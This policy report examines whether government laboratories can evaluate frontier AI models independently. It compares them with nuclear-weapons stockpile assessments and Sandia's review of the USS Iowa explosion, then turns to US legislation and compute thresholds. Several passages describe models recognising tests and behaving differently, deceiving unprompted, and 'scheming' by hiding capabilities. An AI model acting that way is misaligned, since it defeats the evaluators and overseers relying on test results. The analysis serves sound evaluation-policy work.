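# Public laboratories as independent evaluators of frontier AI models

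## What public laboratories are, and what an independent evaluation requires

A public laboratory is a research or testing laboratory that a government owns or mainly funds. Governments have long used these laboratories where a wrong measurement could lead to deaths or large financial losses, such as in judging whether ageing nuclear warheads still work, comparing face recognition programs, and checking car exhaust emissions. Since late 2023, a few public institutions have also begun to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In the United States, this is done by CAISSI, a testing center inside the Commerce Department that was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. In Britain, it is done by UK AISI, the government's AI Security Institute. The companies that train the models, here called developers, also run tests,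 but they have an obvious stake in the results. A government laboratory has no model to sell, but whether that makes its evaluation independent depends on how the laboratory is set up and who holds a few specific powers over its work.

### Three legal forms

Civil servants run the simplest form of public laboratory. At the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement institute, the government owns the buildings and employs the scientists. American officials call this government-owned, government-operated, and the National Academies' *List of Federal Laboratories* puts NIST's site in Boulder, Colorado, in that class.

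Los Alamos National Laboratory, by contrast, is run by a contractor. During the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, the federal government asked the University of California to run the laboratory. According to *Historical perspective*, an archived account of this arrangement, the government owned the site, buildings and equipment, while the university provided the employees and managers. The staff therefore work for the contractor and are not civil servants, and the government can change the contractor without moving the laboratory. Management of Sandia National Laboratories, another nuclear weapons laboratory, passed from the telephone company AT&T to the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin in 1993.

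The third form is the federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs for the Department of Defense. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes FFRDCs as contractor-operated centers that do research to support a federal agency's mission. Each has a long-term agreement with a sponsoring agency, which funds it and sets its tasks.

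The labels overlap. "Government-owned, contractor-operated" describes who owns the property and who employs the staff. "FFRDC" describes the contractual relationship, and an FFRDC may work in government buildings or in its contractor's own. Los Alamos is both, and so are most of the Energy Department's laboratories. According to Bureauify's *DOE National Laboratories*, a contracting directory, the only exception among the department's national laboratories is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the government runs itself. NIST is also government-run, but the National Academies' list gives its cybersecurity center in Rockville, Maryland, as a contractor-operated FFRDC. Saying that a government laboratory tested a model therefore doesn't establish who employed the testers or which rules bound them.

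### The FFRDC bargain

Section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the US government's rulebook for buying goods and services, covers these centers under the title *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. A center gets access to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary data, "beyond that which is common to the normal contractual relationship". It can also use government employees, equipment and buildings. In return, it must operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It must also be free of organisational conflicts of interest, meaning ties or duties that could bias its judgement or give it an unfair advantage. The government does not intend the center to use its privileged position to compete with private firms, because no company wants to show its designs to a laboratory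 that might bid against it next year.

The government rewrote the regulation in 2025, and the rule is now in section 35.402 of the new text, *FAR Overhaul*. Much of the rewriting only simplifies the language, but a law firm's marked-up comparison, Schwabe's *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting* (2025), shows two substantive edits. The first replaces a statement that competing with industry was "not the Government's intent" with one that FFRDCs "must not" do it. The second drops for-profit organisations from the outside customers whose work a sponsor might allow or limit, leaving only other federal agencies, state or local governments and non-profits. The new list only gives examples, so it does not plainly forbid a developer from hiring an FFRDC to test a model, but it provides less support for such a deal than the old one did.

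A laboratory's contract determines which wording binds it. In its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35*, the Department of Defense told its contracting officers to use the new text from 1 February 2026. The permanent version is not yet final. The council in charge of the regulation put Part 35 out for public comment on 18 September 2026, according to *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) by the law firm Wiley.

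An FFRDC's sponsoring agreement lasts at most five years, and before renewing it the sponsor must review, among other things, whether the center has remained objective and independent. The agency that pays for the work therefore also judges the center's independence. This is a sensible check on a center that drifts towards industry, but it works poorly when the pressure comes from the agency itself. The FAR governs dealings between the government and its contractors. It can give an FFRDC access to government files and to material that suppliers have handed over, but nothing in the FFRDC rule requires a developer to provide an unreleased model.

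### Measuring what a model can do, and what it tends to do

An evaluation is a set of tasks for a model and a way to score its answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member group of government AI institutes, recommends a series of steps in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Testers first write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. Nobody can directly observe an ability such as mathematical reasoning, so they choose tasks that plausibly stand for it. They then settle the prompts, settings and scoring rules, try everything on a small sample, and do the full run. Afterwards they read transcripts, because a score can mislead if, for example, the model misread the instructions or found a file of solutions left in the test environment.

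Much of the work goes into elicitation, which means drawing out abilities that a model has but does not show by default. A model that fails with a clumsy prompt may succeed with a clearer one or with more time to reason, so testers adjust and try again. If they tune their prompts on the questions used for the final score, that score overstates the model's ability. As a rule of thumb, the guidance recommends setting aside a handful of questions for exploration, using 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and keeping the remaining 20 to 30 per cent unseen until the final run.

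This suits a search for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause severe harm if used. UK AISI listed chemical and biological misuse and offensive cyber skills among them in an early account of its priorities. In these tests, success is stronger evidence than failure. Breaking into a realistic test network more or less settles that a model can break into networks of that kind, but a failure could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers prompted it badly.

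Misalignment is a separate target, meaning a model's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers or users, whatever its abilities. Tests for it are among what the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls propensity evaluations. These measure how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, and the 2026 guidance does not cover them. A propensity test for deception measures how often the model deceives someone when nobody has pushed it to, rather than whether it can do so when given every help. Elicitation can distort the result, because coaxing a model into lying mostly shows that it is able to lie. The rate also depends on the situation, so somebody has to guess which situations will come up in real use.

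Another problem is evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is probably being tested and may behave differently as a result. The guidance says this could prevent results from carrying over to the real world, and warns that a model may suspect it is being tested without saying so. A driving test has the same weakness, since a candidate who drives carefully with an examiner in the car may still speed when alone.

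A public laboratory can be good at testing what a system can do under set conditions without being good at testing a system that may react to being measured. Decades of careful measurement prepare it fairly well for the first task but less well for the second.

### Four questions about independence

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) gives the most usable account of what independence would require. It defines independent evaluators as those who use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and report what they find, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure for the tests. It also requires that evaluators be able to run and repeat the tests in practice, and that their institution last long enough to keep doing so. For example, an evaluator may be free to publish its findings but lose the computing power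 it needs to repeat the tests.

A public laboratory's independence depends mostly on who pays, who grants access and can withdraw it, who chooses the tests, and who can stop publication, all of which an outsider can check.

Private evaluators do not yet have a good source of funding. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropy unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund. That would make evaluators less dependent on any one developer, but they would still depend on the industry as a whole. Public money at least avoids dependence on developers. An evaluator's independence depends on whether its funder can withdraw at will. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource for as long as it runs, because the donor cannot cancel it at will, but they treat free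 computing credits from an AI or cloud company as only partly the evaluator's own. On that reasoning, a multi-year sponsoring agreement protects a laboratory's independence well until it is due for renewal.

**Who grants access.** Access is harder for a public laboratory, because its budget does not give it access to unreleased models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically share non-public information with outsiders through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Even if the developer makes no threat, an evaluator that will also need access to the next model has a reason to be lenient about the current one.

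The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission legal powers to access AI models. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, welcomed draft rules under which those powers would cover a model's weights (the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves), the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access available to the developer's employees. The group argues that testers cannot detect some serious risks if they can only send a model questions and read its replies.

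**Who chooses the tests.** Adan and colleagues distinguish framework authority from content authority. Framework authority is the power to decide what counts as harm, which metrics apply and how to analyse the results. Content authority is the lesser power to contribute tasks, data or languages to a framework that someone else has set. A laboratory that writes hundreds of questions for a developer's own test plan has only content authority. Secrecy matters too, because a developer that can see the test questions can train its next model on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for audit criteria to be protected against gaming, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy from the developer just as the developer needs security from them.

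**Who can stop publication.** Canada's federal innovation department (ISED) recommends in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators publish as much as they can, enough for others to judge the quality of the work and, where feasible, to repeat it. The FFRDC rule requires full disclosure to the sponsor but gives the laboratory no right to publish over the sponsor's objection. The same part of the FAR calls for the agency to share research results with the rest of government and the private sector.

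### Passing on one question and failing on another

In practice, an institute can have some of these powers without the others. The clearest evidence comes from the joint tests that the international network ran in 2024 and 2025. Adan and colleagues reviewed the reports of all three exercises and coded what each of the ten member institutes did. They distinguished design authority, the power to decide what to test and how, from infrastructure authority, control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that a test needs.

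Kenya's institute took part in the July 2025 exercise on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Its researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and are listed as co-authors of the report. But according to the reports, the lead institute ran Kenya's tasks on the models, and the scoring used the lead institute's instruments. The automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best placed to catch the errors in Kiswahili had little control over the tool that made them. Kenya's institute partly passes on who chooses the tests but fails on access, because nothing on record shows that it could have rerun its own tasks.

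By contrast, the EU AI Office, the Commission's body for general-purpose models, ran models in the same exercise but used tests that others had designed, even though it is the institution responsible for the access powers in the AI Act.

Canada, a rich country, has no documented model runs in any of the three exercises, so poverty does not explain the pattern. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the reports cannot show whether Canada and Kenya wanted this arrangement. A sensible division of labour would look the same in the reports.

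The same study covers twelve evaluation projects in Africa. Projects where the African team controlled only the design never rated above "partial" for independence. Only two projects reached "high", and in both the African team controlled the design and the resources. This result is partly true by definition, because the framework counts the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. It is still a fair warning for a well-funded American laboratory. An FFRDC could have public money, secret test questions and first-rate staff, but if it ran every test through an account that the developer could close, it would be independent in its funding and choice of tests but not in its access to the model.

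### Independent of whom?

Most writing about AI evaluation focuses on independence from the developer. Brundage and colleagues go further and call for auditors free from "commercial or political influence". They prefer an ecosystem of private auditors, partly so that the public need not rely entirely on governments for technical expertise. The definition that Adan and colleagues use also requires independence from anyone who supplies the infrastructure, which for a public laboratory is usually the government.

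Each of the four questions therefore needs to be asked twice, once about the developer and once about the government. When a NIST scientist tests a model, the developer does not pay the scientist's salary and has no say over promotion, which is a real advantage over a private auditor who depends on the developer's fees. But the Commerce Department employs the scientist, decides which tests deserve staff time, and may have views on what the report should emphasise. At Los Alamos or Lincoln Laboratory, the scientist works for a contractor rather than directly for the agency. That adds some distance from the agency, but the contractor wants its agreement renewed and may also have business with AI companies.

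Governments also have a stake in the results of an evaluation. They buy frontier models, they want their national industry to lead, and an administration may be on good or bad terms with a particular company. If a laboratory reports that a model is safe after its sponsor has already bought that model, a reader has grounds for doubt even if the developer had no part in the evaluation.

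## How laboratories have judged weapons and accidents

Nuclear weapons are an extreme case of the United States government having to judge its own purchases. It pays for the warheads, owns them, and depends on the laboratories that designed them to report whether they still work. Wallace (2018), in *Developing the Annual Assessment*, puts the number of American nuclear tests at 1,030, the last a Los Alamos design that exploded under the Nevada desert on 23 September 1992. The government then began a moratorium on testing, which had been the most direct way to check the warheads, and the laboratories had to find other grounds for confidence.

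### A yearly verdict without a nuclear test

President Bill Clinton ordered a yearly assessment of the nuclear stockpile in 1995, when he announced his support for a treaty banning all nuclear tests. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but the assessment continued and Congress later wrote it into law. The current statute, the U.S. Code's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*, requires the heads of three laboratories and the commander of U.S. Strategic Command each to assess the weapon types they answer for and to state whether the country needs an underground test to settle any doubt. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratories design the parts that produce the nuclear explosion, and Sandia designs most of the rest of the warhead.

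GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007), a study by Congress's audit agency, describes the evidence behind these verdicts. Technicians pick weapons at random each year, take them apart, inspect them, and test them in laboratories or in flight. A defect that might matter leads to an investigation of its cause and how widespread it is. Physicists also simulate the nuclear explosion on computers and check the simulations against records of past underground tests.

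Los Alamos and Livermore judge weapons using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. For each factor critical to the weapon, they calculate a margin, which is the distance between the expected performance and the point of failure, and the uncertainty in that calculation. In an invented example, part of a warhead must deliver 100 units of energy and the simulation predicts 130, so the margin is 30. That margin comfortably covers an uncertainty of 10 units but not one of 35. The laboratories can therefore lose confidence in a weapon that hasn't changed if they learn that they understand it less well than they thought.

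The annual assessment cycle takes about 14 months. Shalles (2020), in *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process*, describes the calendar at Los Alamos. In January the laboratory's sponsor, the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), sends a letter listing what each report must contain. The managers responsible for each warhead then draft the reports with their counterparts at Sandia. Los Alamos specialists comment on a draft in March, and outsiders, including Livermore and the military, comment on another from late April. The final reports come out in late July. They summarise work already under way and contain no new calculations or experiments. The director then hears briefings from the warhead managers and from two sets of critics, and signs a letter to the secretaries of energy and defense by the end of September.

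The secretaries may add comments, but the law requires them to pass the letter to the president "without change" by 1 February, and the president must forward it to Congress by 15 March. If the president misses that deadline, the laboratory directors and the commander must brief the congressional defence committees themselves by 31 March. These rules strongly protect an unwelcome finding, but few people ever see one because the law also requires the whole package to be classified.

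According to GAO, NNSA warned the laboratories in its instructions not to use the reports to advocate for particular upgrades, buildings or technologies.

### Rival laboratories and red teams

Each director must appoint a red team of experts from all three laboratories to challenge the laboratory's own assessment. GAO found that red team members could interview staff without warning management, and that some were retired employees, which officials thought made them more independent. But the teams had no budgets of their own and could not run experiments, so they could point out weak arguments but could not test the laboratory's measurements against their own.

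Los Alamos and Livermore assess each other's weapons through the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process, which their directors and NNSA set up in 2008. Four Livermore teams judge the Los Alamos bomb and warheads, and Los Alamos does the same for Livermore's. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) explains that each laboratory uses its own simulation programs and its own mathematical account of how plutonium behaves under pressure, so the second assessment doesn't just repeat the first. Similar answers give both laboratories more reason to believe the results, and when the answers differ, the laboratories look for the cause and usually learn something about the physics.

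The statute gives such rival teams all the inspection and underground test data for every weapon in the stockpile, and allows them to make their own calculations and pursue their own experiments. NNSA "may" establish these teams, whereas red teams are compulsory. The timing of their reports is odd, because in the calendar that Shalles describes, the Livermore teams brief the Los Alamos director in August but deliver their written reports in December, after the director has signed.

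The National Academies committee judged peer review at the three laboratories to be generally healthy. Each laboratory took part in roughly 800 weapons-related reviews a year, about half of them purely internal. But the committee's best examples of errors caught came from people outside the usual group of reviewers. Sandia's in-house reviewers had missed a mathematical error in a safety signal for a warhead's arming and firing system. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found it, and the US Air Force made changes as a result. Los Alamos and Livermore had also disagreed about how much the ageing of plutonium mattered until someone with a background in nuclear fuel but not weapons suggested an approach that both laboratories adopted.

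The National Academies committee found few cases in which review had forced a major change. It suggested that this was because the designers are good and catch many of their own mistakes while preparing for expert review. The committee also looked for problems that peer review had missed and found no clear example. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because without nuclear tests, a mistake that both laboratories share could go undetected for decades. But the committee thought that explosive testing would have revealed few, if any, of the problems that reviewers did find, because a test shows whether a design worked but reveals little about why.

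The committee's main worry about the rivalry was that it might fade. Staff and managers were moving between Los Alamos and Livermore, and the Energy Department was encouraging the two laboratories to share programs and methods. Sharing saves money but removes the differences that make a second opinion worth having. The committee recommended that the laboratories keep separate design teams with different approaches.

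It also matters that the rival team reports to the director who asked for the review and that no funding depends on the result. In a competition in the 2000s to design a new warhead, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, by contrast, each laboratory criticised the other's design in a large meeting in front of its potential customers, NNSA and the Defense Department. The criticism improved both designs, but it also left resentment between the laboratories and distrust of NNSA, which the committee could still detect years later.

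### How long does a plutonium pit last?

The plutonium core of a nuclear weapon, called the pit, is a sphere or shell that conventional explosives crush to start the chain reaction. Plutonium is radioactive, so it slowly damages itself. The longer pits last, the smaller the factory the United States needs to replace them, and the longer it may be able to wait before building one. Martz and Schwartz (2003), in *Plutonium*, called the minimum pit lifetime a key variable in planning the size and schedule of a factory the government had proposed.

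Arms Control Wonk's *Pu* (2006) quotes a newspaper report that the earlier estimate of pit lifetime started at 45 years. Most American pits dated from the later Cold War, so NNSA's old assumption would have meant serious trouble from about 2025, according to Scientific American's *An Unanswered Question at the Heart of the U.S.’s Nuclear Arsenal*.

Los Alamos and Livermore spent five years on a better estimate. They reanalysed underground tests that had used pits of different ages, measured old plutonium, and simulated how a weapon with an aged pit would perform. To see further ahead, they also aged samples artificially by adding plutonium-238, which decays much faster and so causes decades' worth of damage in a few years. They found that some of the damage to the metal repairs itself, and saw no sign of the internal holes that make some reactor materials swell.

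They defined a pit's lifetime as the time T when the shrinking margin equals the uncertainty, or M(T) = U(T). In the simplest case, the uncertainty stays constant and the margin falls by a steady amount S each year, so T = (M₀ − U₀)/S, where M₀ and U₀ are the values for a new pit. The invented warhead above has a margin of 30 and an uncertainty of 10. If ageing reduces the margin by 0.2 units a year, the pit lasts 100 years. If the true rate is 0.4, it lasts 50. For weapons with little initial margin, the calculated lifetime also depends heavily on how the scientists combine their errors.

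Congress required an outside review of this work, and NNSA assigned it to JASON, a panel of independent scientists, mostly academics, who advise the government. *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007), the public summary of that review, describes briefings that ran from July 2004 to June 2006, shortly before the laboratories' deadline. The panel asked whether the laboratories were studying the right properties, whether artificially aged plutonium was a fair substitute for naturally aged plutonium, and whether their lifetime estimates were scientifically defensible.

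The results came out in November 2006. According to NNSA's *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability* (2006), the laboratories estimated that most pits in most weapon types would last at least 85 years. JASON concluded that most types had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years, and that the laboratories had fixes planned or under way for the others. Both figures are minimums, and they cover slightly different groups of pits. JASON reviewed the laboratories' nearly finished analysis and did not measure plutonium itself, so the two figures are not rival measurements.

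Hemley and colleagues approved the work but wanted further checks on several weapon types within weeks, and the laboratories had largely done them by the time the summary appeared. The panel also noted that the laboratories had measured the strength of old plutonium under slow, gentle loading, which may reveal little about how it behaves in an imploding bomb.

These assessments were not fully independent. NNSA funds the laboratories, put the questions to JASON, and decides what the public may read. The reviewers belong to a small profession, and Los Alamos makes pits, so it stood to gain from a finding that the country needed more of them. The laboratories nevertheless reported much longer lifetimes than the old estimate, which weakened the case for a new factory. That result deserves extra weight because it went against the interests of those reporting it. JASON was similarly willing to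 disappoint NNSA and the laboratories in 2009, when it rejected their claims that the country had to replace warheads to keep the arsenal reliable (Kristensen and Oelrich 2009, *JASON and Replacement Warheads*).

Congress asked for a new study of plutonium ageing in 2018, but NNSA, JASON and Senate staff agreed to start with a short letter because a full study would take more than one summer. In the letter, which NNSA (2020) passed to Congress, JASON said the laboratories had not given ageing research enough priority over the previous decade. It found no impending problem, but urged the government to restart pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible". Liang (2026) reports in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* that NNSA justified its production plans partly with this letter, which was far less thorough than the 2006 review.

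The letter also said that the simulations might not be valid for very old pits. This limits the system of rival reviews, because both teams could make the same error. Los Alamos and Livermore use different programs, but both check them against the same historical tests, and the stockpile is now reaching ages those tests did not cover.

JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) found less cause for concern. The laboratories began to see some ageing effects after 2010, but the panel judged that plutonium in the stockpile "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes do not cast doubt on present performance. It also warned that statistical analysis of old data, collected for other purposes, is difficult and risky, and called for rigorous outside review of such analysis.

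Outsiders can't do that reviewing. A copy of the JASON summary supplied in July 2026 had both pages of text blacked out. NNSA released the same pages in readable form on 7 August but withheld the full report. Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores* reports that a 2012 Livermore study found no unexpected ageing problems for at least 150 years, yet two years later the defense secretary, Chuck Hagel, cited ageing plutonium as a reason to make new pits. The basis for his concern was also classified. NNSA replies to such objections that the reassuring figures cover most weapon types but not all. That may well be correct, but readers can't check it.

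### The explosion aboard USS Iowa

On 19 April 1989, five bags of propellant ignited in an open gun while the crew of the battleship USS Iowa was loading it. The explosion killed 47 sailors. The Navy investigated itself and announced in September that one of the dead, the gun captain Clayton Hartwig, had most probably caused the explosion deliberately.

GAO's *Battleships* (1991) describes the evidence for this. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had prepared a psychological analysis, and Navy investigators concluded from it that Hartwig was capable of such an act. Technicians had also found foreign material on the shell's rotating band, a copper ring that grips the inside of the barrel. At first they took it for traces of a bomb with a timer. An FBI laboratory found no evidence of one, and by October the Navy had switched to a chemical device made of calcium hypochlorite, brake fluid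 and steel wool. It should have caused concern that the Navy changed its explanation of the bomb but kept the same suspect.

It worried Congress. Senators Sam Nunn and Howard Metzenbaum and Representative Mary Rose Oakar asked GAO to examine the case, and GAO asked Sandia to check the rotating band and shell for traces of a device, test the propellant, and review the Navy's methods. The Navy did not commission the review, nor did it run Sandia, which belongs to the Energy Department. The two were not fully separate, however, because Sandia also designs parts of the warheads that Navy submarines carry.

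Its final report, which GAO published as *U.S.S. Iowa Explosion* (1991), examines the supposed bomb's ingredients one at a time. The chemists looked for the same materials in places where a bomb could not have put them. They found steel wool on the shells of the turret's other two guns, which had not fired, and in the forward grooves of the exploded gun's own shell, which a metal seal had protected from the blast. The fibres from all these places looked alike and came from more than one pad of steel wool. None of the fibres from the suspicious area had melted, although they should have melted in the explosion.

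The evidence for the other ingredients was also weak. Sandia found calcium and chlorine at similar levels elsewhere in the turret, and much higher levels of chlorine on shells from the Navy's own tests with chemical devices. The supposed brake fluid matched Break-Free, a liquid that crews used to maintain the guns. Workers had poured a large quantity of it into the barrel to free the stuck shell. The Navy also had a scrap of plastic, supposedly from the bag that held the device, but had kept no record showing that it came from the rotating band.

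Sandia had access to nearly all of the Navy's evidence. However, it could not examine a single encrusted fibre with unusually high calcium, which the Navy had stressed, or any fibre like it.

Sandia also tested its own theory, that an impact had ignited the powder. A mechanical rammer normally pushes the powder bags into the gun at one or two feet per second and leaves a gap behind the shell. On the Iowa it had pushed them up against the shell. The Navy knew this but had ruled out impact as a cause. Sandia's engineers noticed that each bag had a top layer of loose pellets, added to bring it up to the right weight, and that the number of pellets varied. When there were only a few, each took more of the force of an impact. Small-scale drop tests showed that such pellets could fracture and throw off burning particles, which could ignite the black powder in the next bag. Faster ramming made this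 more likely.

Sandia recommended that the Navy repeat the experiment under real gun conditions. Powder bags ignited in the Navy's tests in May 1990, and the Navy stopped firing the big guns on all four battleships. At a Senate hearing the next day, Nunn said the findings would "essentially eviscerate the Navy's conclusion", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *GAO’s Report to Senate Fails to Back Iowa Blast Theory*. The Navy reopened its investigation with Sandia's help. In October 1991 it withdrew the accusation against Hartwig, said it could not determine the cause, and expressed regret to his family.

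Sandia could neither prove nor disprove that somebody had planted a device. It showed that the Navy's evidence did not point to one and that an accident was physically possible. Those findings were enough to make the accusation untenable.

### Which of these conditions AI evaluation has

Nobody in the United States has the kind of access to a frontier model that Livermore has to a Los Alamos warhead. By law, a rival weapons team gets the full record and may run its own experiments. AI evaluators mostly get what a developer agrees to in a one-off contract, and a second laboratory that wanted to repeat the tests would have to negotiate its own contract. The European Commission has broader legal powers, but they give access to one regulator and don't create a rival team with equal rights.

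Even equal access would not guarantee an independent second opinion. Los Alamos and Livermore learn from each other because their programs and assumptions differ. Two AI institutes that share the same test questions and automated scorer will tend to repeat each other's errors. The weapons laboratories are also candid with each other partly because no sale depends on the outcome. Candor would be harder in AI, where a finding about a frontier model can delay a release or lose the developer a contract. The warhead competition is probably a better guide than the quiet annual reviews to how developers would react.

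AI evaluators have an advantage in direct testing. The Iowa's gun exploded once, and nuclear designers cannot explode a warhead to see whether it works. An evaluator with access can run the same model thousands of times and change one condition at a time. A model breaking into a realistic test network is the same kind of evidence as a powder bag catching fire in a drop test. The comparison does not hold for misalignment, because a model, unlike powder, can recognise a test.

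Sandia's approach to the steel wool still applies to misalignment. The Navy found unusual material where it expected a bomb, and did not properly check whether the same material was common elsewhere. An evaluator who finds a transcript in which a model seems to be plotting should look for similar passages in ordinary runs, where the model has nothing to gain by plotting. If they are just as common there, the transcript is poor evidence of a plot.

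Public AI institutes also have a client other than the developer, much as Sandia had a client other than the Navy. Their position is weaker when the government itself has a stake in the answer. Congress avoided that problem twice, by ordering the JASON review and by sending GAO to Sandia, and it could do the same with a disputed government verdict on an AI model. But reviewers would still need the developer's consent or a new law to examine an unreleased model, because it is private property, whereas the Navy's shells and powder belonged to the government.

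AI evaluation falls somewhere between the two precedents in how much is published. Sandia's report names its investigators, gives their qualifications, and explains its reasoning in enough detail that a Navy chemist could dispute its analysis of individual fibres. The annual stockpile letters are entirely secret. AI evaluators have good reason to withhold some things, such as test questions that developers could train on and instructions that could help somebody build a weapon. Neither reason justifies withholding the scoring rules, the number of attempts, or how much access the developer allowed. Without those, a reader has little more to go on than the two-page plutonium summary provides.

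## Choosing which institution should do the evaluating

The United States has not settled who should evaluate frontier models. Two senators want to give the job to the Energy Department, while President Donald Trump has given much of it to the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's codebreaking and electronic spying agency. Others have proposed contractor-run centers, a much larger CAISSI, or licensed private auditors. These candidates differ in their expertise, what they can pay and how soon they could start, but they differ most in whether a developer could refuse to be evaluated by them.

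### The Energy Department bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require every developer of a model above a certain size to take part in an evaluation program. The energy secretary would have 90 days to set up the program. Developers would have to hand over their models' code, weights and training data on request. Releasing a model without complying would be illegal, with a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation.

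The bill also counts a company as a covered developer once it takes steps to start a large training run. The program could therefore ask about a model the company uses only internally, which a rule triggered by release would miss.

The developer must participate in the program but could still release a model that failed every test. The program mainly produces information: a formal report for each developer and a plan for permanent oversight. The secretary must send the plan to Congress within 360 days and update it every year. The program ends after seven years unless Congress renews it. Seven years is reasonable for an experiment and is longer than the five-year limit on an FFRDC's sponsoring agreement.

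The minimum fine comes to $365 million a year, and the bill provides no other penalty. Training an industry-scale model can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group. A small developer could not afford the fine, but a large one might treat it as another cost of launching a model.

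S. 2938 covers misalignment as well as dangerous capabilities. The incidents it lists include "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do. The program would offer classified tests, use red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers and, where feasible, arrange blind evaluations and third-party assessments. But some of the bill's definitions are too loose to test. Its "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions or programming, which would cover ordinary software bugs. Another listed incident is a significant erosion of healthy labor markets, which a red team cannot produce in a test environment. Because the bill doesn't assign anyone to decide what to measure, the program's staff would have to do so, which would give them considerable power.

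Another of the program's duties could damage its relations with developers. It must propose ways for the government to prevent or manage artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". A developer would be giving its weights to a department that was also working out how the government might take over the company. The threat of a fine could make a developer deliver the files, but it would not make its engineers helpful, and testers often need their advice to get the best performance out of a model.

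The department's laboratories have experience with secret designs and very large computers. Oak Ridge's leadership computing facility costs roughly $200–300 million a year to run, according to *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a separate Federation of American Scientists proposal to expand CAISI. The Federation's laboratory proposal, however, describes the AI work at Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley as aimed at speeding up scientific discovery. Finding out whether a model is hiding something takes different skills. The bill authorises no money to develop those skills, and 90 days is very little time to hire people who have them.

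### A threshold that most Claude models would miss

S. 2938 covers models whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The bill's threshold would therefore exclude those models. The figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first, according to a LessWrong forum post about the disclosure (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

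The word "most" allows for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, were above the threshold and that several Opus models were below it. If so, the bill would still apply to Anthropic as a company but would require testing of only a few of its models.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argues that danger doesn't depend mainly on the amount of training. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his view that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone would miss some capable models, and that it left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25. McCandlish expects this lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains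 more efficiently than they do. That counts in the argument's favour, but outsiders can't check the efficiency claim because developers usually keep their training figures secret. A regulator would have the same trouble enforcing any threshold of this kind.

Lowering the threshold also only delays the date when a given model falls below it. If, for illustration, better algorithms made training three times as efficient every year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would delay that date by log 10/log 3, or about 2.1 years. Congress would then have to make roughly three such cuts during the program's seven years. Each would be slow because, under the bill, a new definition proposed by the energy secretary takes effect only after a joint resolution approving it becomes law.

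Another option is to measure the model instead of its training. Kaplan discusses using pretraining loss, which reflects how well a raw model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on it. But pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns later in training, when it practises tasks such as writing code. A sensible law would probably use training size as a first filter and let the evaluator call in any smaller model that did well on a short screening test.

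### The NSA as judge

President Trump's executive order on frontier models uses a capability threshold. He signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave three departments 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary system for early access. The departments are the Treasury, the Defense Department (which the order calls the Department of War) acting through the director of the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They must consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department, acting through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent institute.

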